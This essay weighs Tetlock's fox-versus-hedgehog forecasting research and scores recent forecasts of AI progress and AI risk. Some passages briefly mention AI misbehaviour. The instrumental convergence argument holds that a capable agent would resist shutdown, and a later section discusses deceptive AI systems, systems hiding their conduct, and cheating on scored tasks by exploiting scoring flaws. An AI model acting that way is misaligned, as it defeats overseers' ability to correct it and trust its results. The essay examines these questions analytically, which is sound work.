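Two people can hear the same arguments and reach different estimates because one fits everything into a single theory while the other weighs several theories against each other. The Greek poet Archilochus wrote that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing, and the philosopher Isaiah Berlin used the line to sort thinkers into two types. Philip Tetlock borrowed the labels for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which reported that foxes were the better forecasters. If AI safety researchers mostly reason from one big idea, as some critics suspect, that finding might be a reason to trust their estimates less.

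### Tetlock's study of political experts

*Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007) describes a study of 284 experts who made about 28,000 forecasts. They included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* (Collins) reports that they typically had a doctorate and 12 years' experience. A question might be whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among the three outcomes. Tetlock compared the experts' answers with those of an imaginary chimp that gives every outcome the same probability.

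Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is how well someone separates the things that will happen from those that won't. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all, because she gives wet days and dry days the same probability.

Tetlock measured thinking style with a 13-item questionnaire, which Overcoming Bias's *Quiz* reproduces. In the most heavily weighted item, people read an explanation of Berlin's distinction and say where they place themselves. Other items cover whether they usually make important decisions quickly and confidently, and whether they can see how both sides in a conflict could be right. Tetlock used the answers to place each expert on a scale from hedgehog to fox, so most people are a mix of the two.

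Overcoming Bias's *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives these results from the book, on an overall score where higher is better:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Chimp | −0.01 |
| All experts | 0.00 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Simple rule that cautiously extends recent trends | 0.035 |
| Statistical models | 0.07 |

Foxes did better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination, but the statistical models beat the foxes by a wider margin than the foxes beat the hedgehogs. Left-wing and right-wing experts were about equally accurate, as were optimists and pessimists.

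Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts and when they held extreme views. They also did worse inside their own field than outside it, whereas foxes did better inside theirs. Tetlock argues that expertise and an attractive theory blinded the hedgehogs. Specialists know more facts they can use to defend their theories, so knowledge may make a hedgehog harder to correct.

Hedgehogs also learned less from their mistakes. Tetlock calculated how far the experts should have changed their minds after an event, given the odds they had stated beforehand. When events surprised them, foxes moved 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs 19%. For events that went as they had predicted, *Expert Political Judgment* gives figures of 60% for foxes and 80% for hedgehogs. Suppose an expert makes one correct prediction, which should raise her confidence in her theory by ten points, and one wrong prediction,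 which should lower it by ten. A fox goes up by 6 and down by 5.9, ending almost where she started. A hedgehog goes up by 8 and down by 1.9, becoming more confident although the evidence was evenly balanced.

### The large breaks that hedgehogs call

Tetlock thinks hedgehogs have some use. Some of them foresaw the civil war in Yugoslavia, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. But hedgehogs also predicted a global depression, nuclear attacks by developing countries and a Dow Jones index of 36,000, none of which had happened by the time of his 2007 talk. In a debate in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the writer Dan Gardner say it is a value judgment whether the hits are worth the false alarms.

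A listener may be able to use a hedgehog's warnings without believing his probabilities. Suppose that 5 of 100 countries will have a revolution. A fox gives each country a 5% chance. A hedgehog gives 20 countries an 80% chance, including four of the five that will have a revolution, and gives the rest 1%. The listener knows from experience that one in five of the hedgehog's warnings is correct, so she estimates 20% for the countries he warns about and 1.25% for the others.

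| Forecaster | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Fox | 0.048 |
| Hedgehog | 0.114 |
| Listener | 0.042 |

The hedgehog has by far the worst score, but the listener beats the fox by using the hedgehog's warnings. This works only if the warnings single out the countries at risk, but Tetlock's hedgehogs were on average also worse than foxes at discrimination. The listener also needs a record of past warnings, which nobody has for human extinction from AI.

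Some of the experts who had wrongly predicted a disaster said they had made "the right mistake", because it is better to overestimate a danger than to underestimate it. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for this, but the hedgehogs still scored worse than the foxes. Experts who defend their forecasts this way also confuse predicting an event with deciding what to do about it. Someone who thinks a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe justifies expensive precautions can say so without raising the estimate.

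### Objections to the fox result

The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2007) argues that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for "chimps", meaning random guessers. Tetlock avoided questions with obvious answers and offered three fairly plausible options for each, so random guessing did quite well. Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for people without expertise, did much worse than the experts. Caplan's objection is a good one to the popular summary that experts know no more than chimps, but it applies less to the comparison between foxes and hedgehogs, because both groups answered the same kinds of questions.

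The economist John Cochrane defends hedgehogs in the Cato Unbound debate. He says that economists are poor at predicting events but quite good at predicting the effects of a policy, and that predicting those effects requires sticking to a few principles. His example is Milton Friedman, who correctly argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down and would eventually produce inflation and unemployment together. Friedman relied on simple logic and ignored the large computer models of the day.

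Much of the case for worrying about AI has this conditional form: if someone builds a system far more capable than people and its goals differ from ours, it will be very hard to control. Cochrane's defence might therefore apply, but Tetlock and Gardner answer that one good example is no substitute for keeping score, and that conditional forecasts are hard to score. The condition is seldom met exactly as the forecaster meant it, so a forecaster who turns out to be wrong can say it was never met.

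Tetlock found that foxes were especially prone to assigning probabilities that added up to more than 1 when a question was broken into detailed scenarios. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, he asked some experts whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the basic question added up to 1, as they should. When he divided the outcomes into combinations of election results, referendum results and economic conditions, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes. After the experts adjusted their numbers to add up to 1 again, the foxes' accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs'.

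The same thing could easily happen with AI risk. A forecaster might put the total risk of catastrophe at 8%. If she were asked separately about engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, a takeover by AI systems and a gradual loss of control, she might find each plausible enough to give it 5%, which would bring her total to nearly 20%. A detailed list of ways people could prevent a catastrophe might lower her estimate just as unreasonably.

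### Open-minded thinking in forecasting tournaments

Tetlock tested many possible explanations of accuracy, including education, experience, fame and ideology, before he settled on thinking style. Patterns found by testing many explanations often turn out weaker in new data. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) tests this one with 743 volunteers from the first two years of the Good Judgment Project. The study measured actively open-minded thinking (the tendency to judge evidence without favouring what one already believes) and need for closure (the wish to reach a conclusion quickly). It also asked the volunteers to rate themselves as foxes or hedgehogs.

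| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Updating forecasts often | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Score on a pattern-recognition test | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Rating oneself as a fox | 0.09 |
| Low need for closure | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.10 means that open-mindedness accounts for about 1% of the differences in accuracy. Mellers and colleagues describe this correlation as statistically significant and the one for foxes as not significant, but the two are almost the same size. When the researchers predicted accuracy from intelligence, knowledge, training, teamwork and open-mindedness together, open-mindedness was no longer a significant predictor, though it had a small effect in a fuller model.

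The true correlation is probably somewhat higher than 0.10. The volunteers rated their own open-mindedness at 5.9 out of 7 on average, so the study included few closed-minded people for comparison. The questionnaire was also imprecise, but correcting for that raises the correlation only to about 0.13. The result is only loosely comparable to Tetlock's original one, because he used 13 questions to identify foxes and Mellers and colleagues used one.

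Frequent updating correlates much more strongly with accuracy, partly because someone who revises a forecast in the last week can use news that wasn't available in the first week. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at first forecasts, the advantage of frequent updaters disappeared, but the other relationships remained.

Open-mindedness may help mainly by making people look for more evidence. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013) compared it with traits such as grit and the enjoyment of hard thinking. Only open-mindedness predicted how well people estimated uncertain quantities, because open-minded people collected more information first. If this explanation is right, open-mindedness should help less when more searching turns up little new information, though it may still help an AI safety researcher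 who has read only one side of the debate.

People choosing forecasters can use better predictors of accuracy than thinking style. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, sort the known signs of forecasting skill into five groups. Roughly from strongest to weakest, these are past accuracy, closeness to the consensus of other forecasters, behaviour such as updating, psychological traits (which include thinking style) and expertise. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy.

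### The two styles in arguments about AI

A hedgehog who is worried about AI might start from the premise that a more capable agent will get what it wants. Such an agent will resist being switched off, according to the thesis of instrumental convergence, and people will fail to stop it because they are less capable. The hedgehog would think the details of how companies train their systems or how governments respond hardly matter, because the conclusion follows from the premise in nearly every case.

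A sceptical hedgehog might start from the premise that new technology always spreads slowly. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, so the hedgehog expects companies to take decades to hand important work to AI, which would give people time to notice problems and fix them. This argument also rests almost entirely on one idea. A new system with surprising abilities doesn't change the conclusion, because the premise is only about how fast people adopt technology.

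Foxes can also be found on either side. A worried fox might combine safety tests of current systems, the poor record of computer security, competition between companies and the instrumental convergence argument, without fully trusting any of them. A sceptical fox might combine slow adoption, the difficulty of killing everyone and the tendency of governments to act after a first serious accident. The first could easily arrive at 10% and the second at 1%, but both could name evidence that would change their estimates.

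Real people are harder to classify. Yudkowsky's estimate of almost 100% and LeCun's of 0% both resemble the hedgehogs' habit of calling things certain or impossible, but we can't tell from a number how someone arrived at it. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week collaboration are also hard to label. The sceptics' belief that the world usually changes slowly sounds like a hedgehog's big idea, but most of them were superforecasters, who may think quite like foxes on other questions, and both groups gave several kinds of reasons. We would need something like Tetlock's questionnaire to find out which group contains more hedgehogs.

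Reasoning from a single premise can be sound. A patent examiner can reject every perpetual-motion machine without studying the gears, because the conservation of energy rules them all out. Tetlock's hedgehogs failed because politics has no laws that reliable. The worried and the sceptical hedgehog each claim to have found such a law for AI, so it makes sense to check their premises for exceptions. The worried hedgehog's premise has to account for existing AI systems that don't always pursue goals consistently, and the sceptic's for technologies that have spread very quickly.

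### Does the foxes' advantage carry over to AI?

Foxes beat hedgehogs partly because they predicted less change. According to LeCompte's summary, all the experts overestimated the chance of change, hedgehogs more than foxes. On most political questions the status quo continues, so forecasters who predict little change score well. But their good scores are weak evidence that they will be right about a question where the status quo may not continue. In the example of the 100 countries, the fox had a much better average score than the hedgehog, but in four of the five countries that had revolutions, her 5% was a worse forecast than his 80%.

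It is also unclear what "no change" means for AI. One forecaster may expect AI test scores to keep rising at their recent rate, while another expects the economy to keep growing at 2% a year. Both are extending a trend, but if the first trend continues for long enough, the second may not. A third pattern is that humanity has survived every earlier technology. This suggests a low risk, although no earlier technology could make its own plans. A fox would weigh all three patterns, but Tetlock's results don't show how much weight each should get.

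Tetlock could also check the forecasts he collected against what happened. His experts predicted events up to five years ahead, which is long enough to include some surprises but far short of 2100. Some hedgehogs complained that five years was too short, and that their theories would prove right about the long-term direction of the world. Tetlock replied that the hedgehogs held such different ideologies that only a few of them could be right. Similarly, hedgehogs who are worried about AI and hedgehogs who are sceptical of the risk can't both be right about this century, and people who have to choose between them today can't wait to see what happens.

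The foxes' willingness to change their minds should carry over to AI risk better than their caution. If AI systems cause a series of increasingly serious accidents, or if much more capable systems turn out to be easy to control, people who respond to evidence will correct their estimates sooner. Hedgehogs on either side can interpret any test result as support for their view. A worried hedgehog can take bad behaviour as evidence of danger and good behaviour as a sign that the system is hiding its intentions, while a sceptical one can dismiss bad behaviour as an ordinary bug and treat good behaviour as proof of safety. But updating helps only if there are warnings before a catastrophe, and the two sides disagree about whether there will be.

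In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall on 38 near-term questions related to existential risk. Neither group consists of people with only one thinking style, so this result doesn't settle how thinking style relates to accuracy either.

### Hedgehogs in a group

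A thinking style that makes individuals less accurate doesn't necessarily do the same to a group. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts in Tetlock's study was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes.

The diversity-prediction theorem explains how this is possible. Suppose three hedgehogs predict that a technology will arrive in 2022, 2029 and 2040, three foxes predict 2028, 2030 and 2033, and it arrives in 2030. Both groups' average predictions miss by only four months, but the average squared error of the individual predictions is 55 squared years for the hedgehogs and 4.3 for the foxes. The hedgehogs' errors are larger, but they mostly cancel when averaged. Tetlock suggests that each fox already does something similar by averaging conflicting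 considerations before answering, so averaging several foxes' predictions improves accuracy less.

Tetlock's hedgehogs had different big ideas, since they included people with opposing ideologies. If all three hedgehogs in the example had shared a theory and predicted 2038, 2040 and 2042, their average would have missed by ten years. A group of AI safety researchers who all reason from the premise about capable agents would have this problem, as would a group of economists who all reason from slow adoption. A group of foxes can have it too, if they all took their many ideas from the same few books.

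A forecasting panel could therefore gain from a few hedgehogs, provided their theories differ. One might reason from the goals of capable agents, another from slow adoption, another from how accidents happen in complicated systems, and another from competition between states. The organiser would have to choose them carefully, because with only the first two, the average would fall between a very high estimate and a very low one. Adding another person of either kind would then change the average a lot without adding any evidence.

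Hedgehogs can also help a group without making forecasts. Tetlock says the smartest foxes pick fragments of ideas from many different hedgehogs, which they couldn't do if nobody had worked those ideas out. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita combines the styles differently. He asks many experts for facts about a political dispute, such as who wants what and how much influence they have, but not for predictions, and puts their answers into a single model based on game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. In the Cato Unbound debate, he says the CIA and others credit such methods with about 90% accuracy. Tetlock and Gardner call the approach plausible, but they want to know whether the model would beat the plain average of the same experts' forecasts.

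## How groups have performed at forecasting AI

Researchers have scored several groups on forecasts about AI, which are closer to the question of AI risk than Tetlock's questions about politics and economic growth. Most of these forecasts are about capabilities, such as how well an AI system will do on a mathematics test by a certain date. Hardly any are about misbehaviour, such as an AI system deceiving its developers, and nobody can score a forecast of human extinction.

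### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in a tournament on threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Some were superforecasters and the rest were experts, either on one of these threats or on existential risk in general. They first made forecasts alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's work. They could earn money both for accuracy and for persuading others.

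The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results, in which "catastrophe" means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

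The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction (0.38% against 0.074%), although people often cite them as sceptics about AI.

Few participants changed their minds, even among those who argued the most. Some later blamed the format. They debated in written comments, often waited more than a week for a reply, and worked in teams of about a dozen people, mostly under anonymous usernames. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because the concerned and sceptical forecasters who later spent eight weeks arguing, partly in video calls, hardly converged either.

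The two groups differed in their ties to effective altruism as well as in expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the gap between their estimates is partly a gap between people with and without ties to the movement. The organisers also had trouble recruiting experts, and those who agreed to spend months discussing existential risk may take it more seriously than their colleagues do.

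People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. These dangers have little in common technically, so a person's estimate for AI may partly reflect a general sense of how fragile civilisation is. If that sense is wrong, learning more about AI would not correct it.

Participants also predicted one another's forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. The institute is testing whether this skill is an early sign of reliability on long-range questions. However, people tend to expect others to think as they do, so participants with typical views may have predicted the others well without being any better informed.

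The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. In a separate survey of the public, people asked for the risk of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people asked for a percentage. A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would change estimates by a factor of about a thousand. Question wording could therefore explain some of the difference between published AI risk judgments.

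### Scores on the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that the two groups had given to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
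| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress on all four questions, the superforecasters by more. On the Olympiad question, the experts gave the true outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and on the other three, between 2.2 and 3.5 times. Multiplying these ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, but this is valid only if the questions are independent. All four depend on how fast language models improved after 2022, and if they amount to a single question, the results favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

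The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which brought them closer to the truth on AI but further from it on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. People who devote their careers to a technology may tend to be optimistic about it.

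Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

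Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasts. That is several times the difference between the groups, so pooling forecasts would have improved short-range accuracy far more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. The median may have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but it was no more accurate than extending the trend.

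People's accuracy on the 38 short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The institute had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose long-range estimates to trust. Many of the questions were about subjects such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so the comparison is a weak test of whether people who understand AI progress are more worried about AI.

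Commenting on the institute's announcement, one reader noted that some forecasters with outstanding records, including the team Samotsvety, put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that they might have been more likely to notice such cases, which could explain the pattern.

More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030, including one on whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

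### A panel that answers every month

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025, is meant to produce results sooner. It asks the same people new questions about AI each month, so researchers can track how their views change and, as outcomes become known, see who was right. The 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Open Philanthropy paid for part of the research.

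Panelists usually give a range as well as a best guess. For example, a panelist might give a test score a 25% chance of being below 40%, a 50% chance of being below 60% and a 25% chance of being above 80%. The researchers can then separate each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. In the first three surveys, uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts. Someone who consulted a single expert would therefore miss about half of that variation, even if the expert reported their uncertainty honestly.

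The experts disagreed a great deal, but their professions explained little of the disagreement. The researchers compared every pair of professions on every question related to the speed of progress, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists have a reputation for scepticism, but as a group they were no more sceptical than industry staff. Picking one economist, one engineer and one policy analyst may therefore produce no wider a range of forecasts than picking three economists, although people from different professions might still give different reasons.

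One of the panel's best-known results came from misreading its own survey question. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid case, AI would outdo any human software engineer and develop new cancer treatments by itself. The question asked what percentage of panelists would say, in December 2030, that the rapid case best matched reality. Experts answered 23%, which the first report presented as the chance they gave the rapid case.

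The share of experts expected to choose an outcome is different from the probability of that outcome. An expert might be certain that progress will be moderate but think 23% of her colleagues will call it rapid. She would answer 23%, even though she gives rapid progress no chance. Another expert might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will call progress rapid, and that otherwise no one will. The share he expects, on average, is also 23%. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the problem, the blogger titotal published a full analysis of it, and the institute changed the wording in its report. Copies of the original paper still present the 23% as a probability.

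*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between them by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. Nine months of events seem to have done more to bring experts and superforecasters together than months of paid persuasion did in 2022, although this question was about AI's importance, not its dangers.

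Panelists also estimated when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as an AI system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, gave 2050 as the middle estimate of the date. The superforecasters gave the same probability and a date of 2047.

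### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Panelists in the spring survey also forecast time horizons, a measure from the testing organisation METR. METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI system attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the system's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Its 80% horizon, which is always shorter, is the length at which the curve predicts success 80% of the time.

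The panel forecast the best 80% horizon that any system would reach by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the panelists expected it to roughly double in eight months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and only about 20 minutes below the other two.

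METR's newer results use a different measure, the 50% horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public systems had reached a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours by November, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure is about eight times the panel's 3.4 hours, but the difference in measure could account for that gap. In early 2026, the best 50% horizon was about 12 hours, also eight times the best 80% horizon of 1.5 hours.

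The 27 hours can be compared with a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher now at METR. In January 2026 she predicted that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40. By March she thought this was much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the record had risen from about 5 hours to about 12 in under three months. In November, however, it looked as if she had corrected a good forecast too soon.

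Even this comparison is rough. METR warned in May that its old tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the November figure comes from a newer and harder set. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also finds that the horizons depend heavily on METR's estimates of how long people take. If those estimates were all off by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so forecasts of how fast horizons grow are easier to score than forecasts of their length.

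### Who underestimated AI, and by how much

The broadest review of recent AI forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), ranks the groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. He sits on the institute's panel and argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he took part in the forecasting he reviews.

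The table gives some of the forecasts he discusses, along with the expert panel's forecast for FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student days to solve.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 (median expert); 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
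| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a great open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The forecasts for mathematics were the worst. The AI researchers, who had all published at leading conferences, answered in December 2024 and were wrong by 28 years. They were asked about problems like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a prize of $1 million each. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that nobody had solved.

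Todd has an interest in finding that sceptics were wrong, but he is open about his own errors, and most of his numbers match other people's records. The choice of questions matters more, because test scores and revenue rose unusually fast in this period, while most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on total employment or economic output so far. Cautious forecasters would have looked more accurate in a review that gave more space to employment and output.

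The misses also have a common cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 forecasters had to guess whether it would stay fast or return to its earlier pace. Todd says he often put his forecasts halfway between the two. Progress stayed fast, so everyone who hedged this way guessed too low on nearly every question.

Todd's praise for company leaders seems to conflict with AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that tracks prominent predictions. By August it had graded five, and only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and one by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that it would soon write 90% of code. Much of the conflict comes from the scoring. If an executive predicts something within six months and it happens after fifteen,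 the website records a miss, whereas Todd says that anyone who had allowed six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. Five predictions chosen for their boldness are also too few to show how well company leaders forecast.

### Forecasts by safety-minded authors

The AI safety community's most detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI might automate its own development and become far more capable than people in 2027. The group included many numbers so that it could check the forecast later.

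Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write AI 2027, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a milestone that the scenario put twelve months away would take about eighteen. In July, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75%. The 2025 figure also depends on the averaging method. Taking the predictions individually, instead of grouping them by topic first, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

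Some of their individual predictions were too high and others too low. They expected AI systems to score 85% on a test of fixing real software bugs by mid-2025, and the best scored 74.5%. They expected OpenAI's yearly revenue to reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. The 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as their model had implied, but 0.66 times as fast as their published graph showed. The graph contained an error, so anyone scoring the forecast has to choose between the model and the graph.

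Other people in the field had also thought AI might progress faster than it did. Greenblatt (2025) reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having seen fairly good arguments that AI systems might reach a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than its historical rate, but without very large jumps.

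The AI 2027 forecasters were then surprised by how fast AI was progressing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led them to conclude that AI's contributions were making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it had historically been. By that measure, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the company five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, their model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance, even with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress. All the forecasters now think AI that can replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

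This is a good example of a shared error. The forecasters had each chosen their own settings and reached different dates, but they used the same model, and the news surprised all of them. The size of the error is less clear. METR's own estimate of the total speed-up was about twofold, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

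The record of these few prominent individuals can't represent the whole community's. Nobody has scored a representative panel of AI safety researchers against a panel of outsiders on the same questions. The experts in the 2022 tournament come closest to such a panel, since many had ties to effective altruism. They predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did, though still poorly.

### Misbehaviour and catastrophe

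Forecasts of how AI systems will misbehave have no comparable record. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has mainly forecast capabilities and their effects on the economy, science and daily life, because the institute handles most questions about risk in separate projects. The best existing set of questions may be the cruxes from the eight-week collaboration between concerned and sceptical forecasters, but most will not be resolved until 2030.

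Misbehaviour is also harder to score than a test result. If reports of deceptive AI systems double in a year, the systems may have become more deceptive, or people may have used them more, looked harder for deception, or become more willing to publish what they found. A forecaster who predicted a rise could be right for the wrong reason. Reports could also fall because systems had become better at hiding what they do.

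A good question would therefore fix the test in advance. METR's staff already check whether an AI system has cheated on its software tasks, such as by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and adjust the results if it has. Forecasters could predict how often the best system a year from now will cheat on a fixed set of these tasks, with the same people checking in the same way. Forecasters' scores on questions like this would be more relevant to AI risk judgments than their scores on questions about mathematics tests, because the sceptics and the worried disagree about both when capable systems will arrive and how they will behave.

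Waiting does little to show who is better at forecasting catastrophe itself. Suppose one person gives human extinction by 2030 a 2% chance and another gives it 0.02%. The first therefore gives survival a 98% chance and the second 99.98%. If humanity survives, someone who had trusted them equally should raise the chance that the second is the better forecaster only from 50% to 50.5%.

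## Why shared error can point in either direction

Similarity among members of the AI safety community isn't by itself evidence that their estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe are too high, though facts about who joins the community and who pays its members might be. Nobody can score forecasts of such a catastrophe, so people who distrust the estimates often point to this similarity, and most of them conclude that the estimates are too high.

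### What agreement leaves out

Write each member's estimate as x = T + b + e again, where b is the shared error and e the personal one. For the probability of a catastrophe, let T be the figure that someone with all the available evidence would give. Subtracting one member's estimate from another's removes both T and b:

(T + b + e₁) − (T + b + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

The differences between members' estimates reflect only their personal errors. Suppose five researchers put a risk at 18%, 19%, 20%, 21% and 22%. Their shared error is 10 points upward if the right figure is 10%, and 10 points downward if it is 30%. The spread of their estimates is the same in both cases.

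A possible shared error is still a good reason to be less certain. Suppose a hundred researchers make independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. With no shared error, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.5 points around the truth. Adding a shared error with a standard deviation of 10 points, equally likely to go either way, raises that to about 10. The range of plausible answers becomes about twenty times as wide, but its midpoint doesn't change.

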